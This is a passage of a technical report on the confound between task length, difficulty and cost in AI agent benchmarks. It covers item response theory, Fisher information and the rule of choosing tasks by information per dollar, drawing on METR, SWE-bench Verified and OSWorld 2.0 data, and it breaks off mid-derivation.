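# The confound between task length, difficulty and cost in agent benchmarks

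## What do length, difficulty and cost mean for an agent task?

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well AI agents (language models that act through software tools) do work such as fixing a bug or converting a data file. The tasks differ in length (how long a skilled person would need), difficulty (how often agents fail) and cost (the price of an agent's attempt). These properties tend to rise together across tasks. This is a confound, because an observer can mistake an effect of one for an effect of another. It causes trouble for anyone who cannot afford to run every task and chooses those that give the most information per dollar, because this rule tends to select cheap, easy tasks.

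Suppose an evaluator has $500 and wants to estimate one new agent's ability as precisely as possible. She draws her test from a task bank of 200 tasks, the shortest of which would take a skilled person five minutes and the longest a full working day. If one try costs about 50 cents on the shortest tasks and $25 on the longest, she can afford a thousand short tries or twenty long ones. Budgets also limit real evaluations. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public effort to run many agents under common conditions, at roughly $40,000 for nine benchmarks, with only one run of each agent configuration.

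An evaluator pays for each attempt, which is one run of one agent at one task, from the instructions to the final answer. The research organisation METR maintains a well-known bank of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes 170 tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours. A short one is to spot the shell script among four file names (3 seconds), and a long one is to speed up a trading simulation with custom graphics-card code (8 hours). A typical task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. A threshold turns the score into success or failure.

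A language model cannot run commands or open files on its own. It does so through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In METR's basic scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a preset usage limit. Each pass through the loop is an agent step. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so "agent" always means the model and scaffold together.

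### Three properties and who owns them

**Task length** is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. Kwa and colleagues timed professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. They chose that mean because human times spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. For 21 tasks without timings, they used researchers' estimates. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, and they suspect that counting only the successes made their figures for those tasks too low.

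Length also depends on which people are timed. On a handful of tasks from METR's own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A length in minutes therefore means little without a named reference group. Length is still a property of the task, because its definition doesn't involve any agent.

A task's **difficulty** is the ability level at which an agent succeeds half the time, estimated from the results of many agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) shows the usual procedure, which is to record whether each agent succeeded on each task, then fit a statistical model that gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty. The estimate reflects more than intellectual demand. A task looks hard if it is impossible or its scorer is too strict, and looks easy if it resembles something in the models' training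 data.

**Cost** is what one attempt by one agent consumes, in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) or in dollars. It varies even when the same agent repeats the same task, so a planner can only work with an expected cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models released in 2025 four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The most expensive of the four runs typically consumed about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much.

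It is easy to build tasks that pull these properties apart.

- **Long but easy.** Copying 400 text records into a spreadsheet may take a clerk all day. An agent can write one short script and finish in a few steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, makes the same point with rote mathematics, which takes people very long and computers almost no time.
- **Short but hard.** Some puzzles turn on one insight: a person who sees it is done in minutes, and an agent that misses it gets nowhere. Among the hardest METR tasks for their length were two that ask the solver to guess a hidden function when each probe of it is costly.
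- **Cheap but hard.** An agent that gives up early fails at little expense. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and classed 16 of them as premature abandonment, where the agent submitted nonsense or an answer it had not checked. They warn that this may be a quirk of o1.
- **Costly but easy.** A one-line fix can sit in a project whose files are enormous. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) traces 76.1% of the tokens in one set-up (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a small scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified) to operations that read files. The figure covers hard tasks as well as easy ones, but it shows how reading alone can run up a bill.

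How long a task takes can depend heavily on who does it. One METR task asked for simple comments in ten Python files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes, but a contractor needed 93. No model completed it in 30 runs. The task seems short but hard if length is measured by the maintainers' time. METR bases its task lengths on contractors' time, however, and by that measure the agents' failure is not very surprising.

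Cost depends on the agent as well as the task. Ndzomga reports average costs per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified that run from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 in a high-effort setting. Token prices explain only part of this 400-fold difference. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The models that used fewer tokens did so both on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved and on the 100 that all eight failed, so the difference seems to come from the models' general behavior. Length is therefore a function t(task), while cost is a function c(agent, task). Difficulty lies between the two, because each task has a single difficulty value, but a different pool of agents could have produced a different value.

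### How length can raise the other two

Length, difficulty and cost are usually correlated, even though they can easily vary separately. Three mechanisms explain the correlation, and some are better established than others.

**Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail.** Suppose a task is a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and it has the same independent probability of failing each one. Doubling the task's length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. Ord showed that this one-parameter model fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. In Ord's model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the half-life. METR's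 measured ratio was 0.25 for the best AI model he discussed.

**Each step re-reads a growing context.** The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the conversation so far each time. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of text replayed at each. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a 20-step run reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens. A 40-step run reads 1,640,000, almost four times as many.

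Providers reduce the cost of resending text by caching, which means storing text they have already processed and charging less when it is sent again. This lowers the price but not the token count. Even with the discount, Bai and colleagues found that cached text was the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost in every phase of the work. Token use grows more slowly when a scaffold trims or summarises old context, as many do once the conversation nears the model's context limit. The agent's choices matter as much as the number of steps, because a large file opened early keeps adding to the cost of later calls. *TokenCast* (2026), which tries to forecast the remaining cost of a run in progress, therefore has to track both the number of remaining calls and the size of their inputs.

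A successful run ends when the agent submits, but an agent that does not recognise it is stuck may continue until the scaffold cuts it off. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2. The expensive runs contained many repeated views and edits of the same files. In such cases, difficulty raises cost regardless of the task's length.

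Taking more agent steps surely causes higher token use, because of the way the loop works, and anyone can check this by letting a run go on. Failure also has a causal effect on cost, but it raises the cost if the agent persists and lowers it if the agent gives up early. The link between task length and the number of agent steps is only statistical, because human minutes are not an input to the loop. Tasks that take people longer often take agents more steps, since both have to read the same code and run the same tests, but the spreadsheet example shows how this association can fail.

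The link from length to difficulty is the contested one. Ord's chain of subtasks is a plausible causal explanation, but the evidence for it compares different tasks of different lengths. Longer tasks may also be harder minute for minute, or may differ in some other unrecorded way. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that for the commonly observed shapes, the same curve of success against length can come from agents whose risk of failure per minute stays constant, falls or rises during a task, given a suitable mixture of easier and harder tasks at each length. The curve alone therefore can't show how the risk changes during a task. The long tasks that agents still solve are disproportionately the easier ones, which makes the average risk appear to decline. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote, but in 2026 he still replaced the constant rate with one that falls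 as the task goes on, an inference that Zhao says the curve can't support.

Repeated runs of the same task help somewhat. Zhao uses them, under assumptions that the data cannot check, and finds that a constant or falling risk of failure does not fit five leading models in METR's first data release. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even a firm result could mean either that risk rises within a task or that human time measures difficulty only loosely. Separating these explanations requires running one task at several lengths. Until such experiments cover a task bank like METR's, "longer tasks are harder" accurately describes the bank, but it remains a hypothesis that length itself makes them harder.

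### Ability, difficulty and information

To choose among her 200 tasks, the evaluator needs a number for what each result would teach her. Item response theory (IRT) provides one. Psychologists developed this family of models for school and aptitude tests, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review its statistics. The simplest member is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model:

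P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When θ equals b, the agent has a 50% chance of success, which is how difficulty was defined above. The chance rises to 73% when θ is one unit above b, and to 88% when it is two units above. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and analysts usually put it at the average ability of the agents they have tested.

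The two-parameter model adds discrimination, written a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

With a = 2, an agent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and an agent one unit below it 12%. With a = 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so a single result is weak evidence of which of the two agents produced it. Both models assume that a single number, θ, describes an agent's ability and that, once θ is known, results on different tasks are independent. Tasks that share a code base or a trick can violate this independence.

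METR's method is similar, but it replaces the fitted difficulty b with the logarithm of task length. It then estimates the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. Under this method, a long but easy task counts as hard by assumption.

Fisher information measures how much one result should sharpen the estimate of θ. It compares how fast the chance of success p moves when ability moves with how noisy a single result is. In the two-parameter model p changes at the rate a·p(1 − p), and a single success or failure has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives

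I = a²p(1 − p)

Information (I) is largest at p = 0.5, where I = a²/4. The evaluator learns almost nothing from an attempt that is almost sure to succeed or to fail, because they could already predict the result. But the peak is broad, and Ndzomga notes that information falls to half its maximum only when p reaches about 0.15 or 0.85.

Information from separate tasks adds up, and the total limits the precision of the test. The variance of an unbiased estimate of θ is at least 1 divided by the total information, a limit known as the Cramér–Rao bound (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*). In practice, testers use 1/√(total information) as the standard error. Sixteen tasks with a = 1 that the agent passes half the time supply 16 × 0.25 = 4 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.5. To halve that error,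 testers need 64 such tasks, or about 178 tasks that the agent passes 90% of the time, which supply 0.09 units each.

### One round of adaptive testing

But p depends on θ, the ability the evaluator is trying to estimate. Adaptive testing therefore chooses each task based on the results so far. According to Chen and colleagues, it requires a bank of tasks with known difficulties, a rule for picking the next task, a way to re-estimate ability, and a rule for stopping. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses this method on an agent under continuous development. The procedure starts at θ = 0, then repeatedly computes p for every task not yet run, runs the most informative one, and re-estimates θ, until it has run a set number of tasks.

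Suppose the bank holds three tasks, all with a = 1, and before testing the evaluator assumes that the new agent's ability follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

| Task | Difficulty b | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0 | Information if the one-hour task succeeds | Information if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute fix | −2.0 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.073 | 0.134 |
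| One-hour script | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.244 | already run | already run |
| Eight-hour optimisation | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.070 | 0.102 | 0.052 |

The agent's chance of success is closest to 50% on the one-hour script, so she runs that first. If the agent succeeds, her estimate of θ rises to about 0.46 and she runs the eight-hour task next, because it is now the more informative of the remaining two. If the agent fails, the estimate drops to about −0.34 and she runs the five-minute fix next. Either way, the standard error only falls from 1 to about 0.9, so a test takes many rounds.

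Without a starting assumption about the agent's ability, one success would push the estimate to infinity, because a higher ability always explains a perfect record better. Chen and colleagues also warn that picking the most informative task works poorly early in a test, when the estimate may be far from the agent's real ability and the chosen task may be uninformative at that ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) starts from a better estimate by predicting a new agent's ability from its model and scaffold before any task has run. On SWE-bench Verified, that prediction was off by 0.79 units on average. Random choice of tasks, starting from a vague assumption, took about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy.

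So far each task counts as one task, whatever its bill. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) also works this way, picking whichever agent task has the highest expected a²p(1 − p). For the evaluator with $500 a five-minute fix and an eight-hour optimisation are very different purchases, and Krumdick and colleagues put that difference into the rule. They worked mainly with single questions put to language models, not with agents, but costs varied widely there as well: with GPT-4o, an average question from a set about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. Their rule ranks each candidate by information per unit cost:

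score = a²p(1 − p) / expected cost

The evaluator doesn't know in advance how many tokens a new agent will use on a task, so the score's denominator is the average number that previously tested models used on it. The evaluator computes the score for every task in the bank, runs the task with the highest score, updates θ, and repeats until the money runs out.

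## How closely do length, difficulty and cost move together?

Dividing information by cost favours easy tasks if hard ones cost much more, and favours neither kind if hard ones cost no more. How strongly it favours easy tasks depends on how closely difficulty and cost move together, and on how closely each follows length. Researchers have data on all three pairs, but the data come from different task banks and agents, and the statistics aren't directly comparable.

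### Length and difficulty

The main evidence that longer tasks are harder for agents comes from METR's time horizons. Kwa and colleagues gave 16 models released between 2019 and 2025 about eight tries at each task. For every agent they then fitted a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each agent has its own β, whereas the discrimination a in the two-parameter IRT model is set for each task. METR takes t from human timings, so it can estimate one agent's horizon without results from other agents. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that a large family does not dominate the fit.

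The curve is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

With β = 1, doubling a task's length halves an agent's odds of success. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between 1 and about 0.77. They put o1's 50% horizon at 39 minutes. If o1's β were 1, it would succeed on 80% of ten-minute tasks and 14% of four-hour tasks.

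These curves are fairly flat. For the success rate to fall from 80% to 20%, tasks have to become 16 times longer if β is 1, and 36 times longer if β is 0.77. Length is therefore quite a good guide to which task an agent will fail when one takes ten minutes and the other six hours, but a poor one when they take one hour and two.

To test how well length predicts difficulty across the whole task bank, Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models and regressed it on the logarithm of human time. Their chart gives an R² of 0.83 and their text about 0.80, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.9. Length therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation in average success.

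The R² of 0.83 is high largely because the tasks vary so much in length. The longest takes about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Tasks between ten minutes and eight hours cover about a third of that range on a logarithmic scale. If an evaluator kept only those tasks and the scatter around the line stayed the same, the variance due to length would shrink by a factor of nine, and R² would drop to about 0.35. Most agent benchmarks cover a range closer to this narrower one.

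The bank is also three suites joined together. The 66 shortest tasks, all under a minute, are multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions that the models answered from a simple prompt. Another 97 are software tasks of a minute or more, and the remaining seven are research-engineering problems rated at eight hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 100% of the time on the first suite, 58% on the second and 4% on the third. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at the one-minute boundary. Some of the correlation therefore comes from comparing different kinds of work, and nobody can tell from these data how much of it would remain within one kind.

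Tasks of the same length still vary widely in difficulty, and much of this variation is shared across agents. If the tasks in a bank happened to be easy for their length, every agent's horizon would be higher. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend in horizons over time more than any single agent's horizon.

To find what length misses, Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks of a minute or more on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment, a resource that can run out, or a mistake that the agent can't undo. With each additional sign, the success rate was about 8 percentage points further below what length alone predicted, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length didn't (R² = 0.25). Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so messiness may explain some of the apparent effect of length. But Kwa and colleagues chose these signs because they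 expected current models to struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the signs' importance.

The relation between task length and difficulty also differs between benchmarks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is the human time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench tasks, which look far too low.

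Evidence from office work is weaker. XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer from screenshots. In one task, it files an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average, and agents earn a partial score for those they reach. The team called a task hard for agents if five models had a mean partial score below 0.3.

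By that standard, 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 44.4% of those under 30 minutes. Difficulty rises with length, as METR found, but only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents (a mean score above 0.7).

The group under 30 minutes has at most about 33 tasks, and probably far fewer, because only about 30% of the tasks take an hour or less. The team also calls its score thresholds illustrative, and a different cut-off would change these percentages. A mean score is only a rough stand-in for difficulty in the IRT sense.

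Some of the tasks that agents fail are short because people are good at them, which is no reason to expect agents to be good at them too. In one booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent works out from a screenshot where the close button is and clicks there after the advertisement has moved. Checking an edited video is also easy for a person, who just watches it.

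All-or-nothing scoring also seems to strengthen the link between length and difficulty, probably because a long task has more places to fail. When only full completion counted, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of the tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none finished any longer task. Partial-credit scores stayed much higher on the long tasks.

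*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that METR's pattern carries over only partly to general computer use. Part of the disagreement may come from the new benchmark's narrower range of task lengths. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose median task takes about two minutes, and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, whose median task is 48 times as long. Its odds of success fall from about 5.1 to 0.26, which corresponds to a β of 0.77, at the bottom of METR's range. This comparison uses only two points, and the new tasks differ from the old in many ways besides length. But it fits the view that length predicts difficulty much better when comparing tasks of minutes with tasks of hours than when comparing tasks that all take hours.

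### Difficulty and cost

The most direct data on difficulty and cost come from Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*. They took the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs for 34 runs of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and kept the 48 tasks that all the runs shared. They then recalculated the price of each attempt from its token counts:

cost = (I − R − W)·p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O

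I is the number of input tokens. The provider read R of these from its cache and wrote W of them to it. O is the number of output tokens, and each p is the price of one token of that type.

Recalculating the costs showed that the leaderboard's published figure was typically right, but in the worst case it was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the log included cached tokens twice. Some o3 runs were listed at five times what they would cost now because the leaderboard had used OpenAI's old prices. Double counting and outdated prices may therefore account for some of the 400-fold spread that Ndzomga reported from the same leaderboard.

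The harder tasks cost more per attempt. Of the 48 tasks, the 20 with pass rates below 30% cost an average of $4.38 per attempt, 1.69 times the $2.59 average for the 27 with pass rates from 30% to 70%. All 34 runs covered all 48 tasks, so a different mix of agents cannot explain the gap. The only task with a pass rate above 70% cost about $1.30 per attempt, inferred from the study's totals. This fits the pattern, but it is only one task.

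The reason for the gap is less clear. Pass rates and costs come from the same attempts, so hard tasks may cost more because they involve more work or because failing agents keep trying. The comparison also doesn't hold human time constant, so it can't show whether a hard one-hour task costs more than an easy one-hour task.

This gap can lead an evaluator to underestimate the cost of a full benchmark. Ndzomga proposes testing agents only on tasks with historical pass rates of 30–70%, because those give the most information about ability. On the agent benchmarks he studied, this filter cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and kept the agents in nearly the same order. But an evaluator who also used these attempts to predict the cost of a full run would, from the averages above, multiply $2.59 by 48 and get $124, when the average full run costs $159.

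Srinivasan and Menzies measured this error by replaying the logged attempts on a budget of 10% of the cost of a full evaluation. The table gives the median ratio of estimated to true cost over 100 repetitions, where 1 is a perfect estimate. USACO tests agents on programming-contest problems, SciCode on scientific coding, and CORE-Bench on reproducing published research.

| Tasks behind the cost estimate | SWE-bench | USACO | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
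|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-difficulty tasks | 0.796 | 0.986 | 0.822 | 0.834 |
| Random tasks | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.909 | 0.933 |
| A separate random sample, with middle-difficulty tasks used only for accuracy | 1.006 | 1.007 | 0.848 | 1.037 |

On SWE-bench, keeping only the middle-difficulty tasks understates the cost of running the full benchmark by about 20%. To correct this, the evaluator can measure accuracy on those tasks but estimate cost from a separate small sample drawn evenly from the whole task bank, which includes the hard, expensive tasks in their true proportion. This brings the ratio of estimated to actual cost to 1.006.

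The 0.796 figure is for an evaluator who knows every task's pass rate in advance. More realistically, she would spend a tenth of her budget on random attempts to estimate the pass rates, then use tasks outside the middle band when she runs out of suitable ones. Her cost estimate is then much better, at 0.973, because she selects tasks less accurately by difficulty. The cost bias is therefore likely to grow as her difficulty estimates improve, unless she also takes a separate cost sample.

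The repair barely helps on SciCode, where the ratio rises only from 0.822 to 0.848. Skewed costs may be one reason. If a few attempts are extremely expensive, a small random sample usually misses them, so the typical estimate is too low even though the average over many samples is right. The simulated evaluator also skips any attempt that would exceed the remaining budget, which removes expensive ones towards the end. Random tasks also give a low ratio on SciCode (0.909), so the filter can't be the only cause. SciCode is also poorly suited to the filter, because Ndzomga found only four tasks there in the middle band.

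USACO's ratio of 0.986 doesn't establish that difficulty and cost are unrelated in contest programming, because the filter drops easy tasks as well as hard ones. If the easy tasks are cheap and the hard ones expensive, the two errors can cancel. On SWE-bench the filter had only one easy task to drop, so almost nothing offset the loss of the expensive ones.

Token counts follow the same pattern as dollar costs. Bai and colleagues found that, across their eight models, agents had lower accuracy on the SWE-bench Verified tasks where they used more input tokens. The pattern changes when the same agent repeats the same task. When they ranked each agent's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, so the expensive runs weren't much worse than the others.

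*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews studies of token use and concludes that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. Some of the difference surely comes from agents repeating steps without making progress. But cost predicts failure only weakly among attempts at the same task, so much of the difference probably arises because agents fail more often on tasks that are expensive anyway.

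### Length and cost

A task's length can affect the cost of running an agent only through what the agent does, such as how many steps it takes. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes, and on none of the tasks that take people over two hours. The share of tasks that took 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% in the shorter group to 42.9% in the longer one. Agents therefore take more steps on longer tasks, but the groups overlap a great deal, since about four in five of the short tasks also took more than 150 steps. The benchmark stops every run at 500 steps, so these figures may understate how many steps the longest tasks would take.

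For a single agent, the number of steps predicts cost very well. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five SWE-bench tasks, varying the wording of the task and the amount of thinking the model did. Across the 2,390 solved runs in his main analysis, the correlation between log steps and log cost was 0.953.

Step count predicts cost much less well across different agents and settings. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190.5 steps and about $76 per task with one action per step. With several actions allowed per step, it averaged only 103 steps but still cost about $72. MiniMax M3 took 327 steps and cost about $2.40, so ranking these agents by step count would wrongly make it look the most expensive.

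Token counts can also mislead about cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in the tools' output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns finding out what was missing. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because the provider served nearly all of the input from its cache at a discount. A correlation between task length and tokens therefore need not hold between task length and dollars.

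The best direct comparison of human time with token use comes from Bai and colleagues. They used SWE-bench Verified, which includes expert estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each fix, grouped into under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour. In this report's terms these bands measure length, although Bai and colleagues call them "difficulty". The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a task's band and the tokens used on it was 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. If no two tasks shared a band, a correlation of 0.32 would mean that the longer task used more tokens in 66% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

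Token use overlaps between fixes rated as short and fixes rated as long. Of the fixes rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average fix rated over an hour, and 11.1% of the fixes rated over an hour used fewer tokens than the average fix rated under 15 minutes.

Chance differences between runs probably weaken the correlation less than the time bands do. When Smékal repeated a run with identical settings, the typical spread was a factor of 1.34 in either direction. Among four such runs, the most expensive would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold gap that Bai and colleagues measured. They averaged four runs per task, which removes much of this noise. The time bands are coarse, rest on estimates instead of timings, and cover a narrow range. With tasks from one second to 30 hours, the correlation would almost certainly be higher.

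An agent's settings can also affect cost as much as the task does. In Smékal's study, raising the thinking effort from low to maximum increased the average cost from about 12 to 56 cents on the same five tasks. Cutting a full specification down to a brief user story raised costs by 30% overall and by 115% on one task. Four of the five tasks had success rates of at least 98%, so most of these changes in cost came with no real change in the chance of success. When Smékal predicted the cost of one task from the other four, his typical error was 161%. A single trial run costing 11 cents cut the error to 36%.

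The spread of costs in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. The bill for expensive tasks is therefore larger and less certain in dollars, even if the percentage uncertainty stays about the same.

For planning a test, the most useful number would be the exponent γ in

cost ∝ length^γ

If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long costs ten times as much. If γ is 0.5, it costs about three times as much, and if γ is 2, it costs a hundred times as much. The prices in the earlier example, 50 cents for a five-minute task and $25 for an eight-hour one, imply a γ of 0.86. No published study appears to report a fitted value for agents, so we can only narrow the range.

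The two versions of OSWorld allow a crude estimate of γ. The median human time rose 48-fold between them, while the average number of agent steps rose from about 30 to 318 (with Claude Opus 4.7 on the new version), so steps grew roughly as length to the power 0.6. If cost is proportional to steps, it grows with length at the same rate, and γ is about 0.6. If the agent re-reads its whole history at full price on every step, cost grows as the square of the number of steps, and γ is about 1.2. These estimates are only good to an order of magnitude, because the comparison mixes medians with averages and probably involves different agents.

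Kwa and colleagues report that more than 80% of METR's successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would charge. They assume a rate of about $144 an hour, so those runs cost less than about $14 per hour of task length. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the ratio of agent cost to human cost across tasks in METR's data. Among tasks that the agents completed, longer ones did not have higher ratios. Human cost is proportional to task length, so agent cost grew no faster than task length, and γ was at most about 1.

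But this result covers only successful runs, and the long tasks that agents finish tend to be the easier ones. The evaluator also pays for failed runs on long tasks, and including them would probably raise γ.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides an agent's cost on a task by the time the task takes a human, and finds moderate evidence that this "hourly" cost is rising exponentially at the frontier. By his figures, GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, which implies a γ above 3.

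The two positions partly concern different quantities. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes between cost growth from doing larger tasks and cost growth from spending more on a task of a given size. Ord's figures include both, because they concern how much an agent must spend to reach a given time horizon. An evaluator who runs an agent at fixed settings mainly faces the cost of larger tasks, and a γ of around 1 is a reasonable working assumption for her. The uncertainty in γ still matters, because going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks multiplies the price of an attempt by 3.5 if γ is 0.6 and by 12 if γ is 1.2.

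### Which links are strong, weak or unmeasured

Agent steps and cost are the most closely related, as long as the agent and its settings stay the same. Length and difficulty correlate strongly across METR's very wide range of tasks, but visibly less in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where nearly half of the short tasks were hard. On SWE-bench, hard tasks clearly cost more than tasks of medium difficulty, but the evidence from other benchmarks is mixed and comes only from errors in cost estimates. Human time and token use have the weakest measured relation, at least over the narrow range of SWE-bench Verified.

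Nobody seems to have measured length, difficulty and cost for the same tasks and agents over a wide range of lengths. This is a serious gap, because two of the correlations do not determine the third. If length had a correlation of 0.6 with difficulty and 0.4 with cost, the correlation between difficulty and cost could lie anywhere from −0.49 to 0.97. Test builders can close the gap for their own task banks by recording the human time, the result and the cost for every attempt. These records would also show whether hard tasks cost more than easy ones of the same length, which none of the published comparisons can show.

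## Why does dividing information by cost favour cheap, easy tasks?

The price of an attempt can vary far more than the information it gives. At equal discrimination, a task that the agent passes 90% of the time gives over a third as much information as one it passes half the time, while prices in the evaluator's bank of 200 tasks differ by a factor of 50. When she divides information by price, price therefore tends to determine the ranking.

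### Three ways to spend $20

Suppose she can buy three kinds of task, all with a discrimination of 1, and there are plenty of different tasks of each kind.

| Price per attempt | Chance of success | Information | Information per dollar | Attempts for $20 | Standard error after $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 20 | 0.75 |
| $4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 5 | 0.89 |
| $20 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.008 | 1 | 2.5 |

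A $4 task teaches her almost three times as much as a $1 task, but $4 also buys four $1 tasks, which together supply 0.36 units against 0.25. To match the precision of twenty $1 tasks, she would have to spend about $29 on $4 tasks or $225 on $20 tasks. (The standard error of 2.5 is only nominal, because it rests on a single result.)

If all three kinds of task measure the same ability, the rule is right. Her total information is the sum, across the three kinds, of the money she spends on each multiplied by its information per dollar. Every dollar she moves away from the kind with the highest ratio lowers that total. For example, swapping four of the $1 tasks for one $4 task loses her 0.11 units.

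A real task bank holds a limited number of tasks at each price, so an evaluator would run tasks in order of their ratio of information to cost, highest first, until the money ran out. If the next task doesn't fit the remaining budget, the total information can fall short of the best possible total, but never by more than the information in that task.

The rule also works in practice on short questions. Krumdick and colleagues used a small number of results from each new model to predict its scores on benchmarks it had not taken. To bring the average error below 7 percentage points, they needed 141,000 tokens when they selected questions for information alone and 22,000 when they divided information by expected cost. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in their data, so assuming one shared ability was a fair approximation there.

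They also tried choosing the cheapest questions regardless of information, and that did much worse, because a cheap question doesn't help if its answer is easy to predict. However, their questions were mostly short with clear answers, and they caution that long, multi-step tasks may draw on abilities their data barely covers.

### How easy is the best task?

The $1 task won because of the particular prices in the table. How far the rule leans in general depends on how fast cost rises with difficulty. The derivation that follows is this report's own calculation, not a published result. It uses the one-parameter model and assumes that each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the cost by the same factor:

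cost = c₀ · e^(κb)

Here b is the task's difficulty, c₀ is the cost of a task with b = 0, and κ (kappa) sets how fast cost grows with difficulty. If κ is 0, hard and easy tasks cost the same. One more unit of difficulty raises the cost by 65% if κ is 0.5 and by 172% if κ is 1. The same increase in difficulty lowers an agent's chance of success from 50% to 27%.

The score of a task is p(1 − p) divided by this cost. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

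ln(score) = ln p + ln(1 − p) − κb − ln c₀

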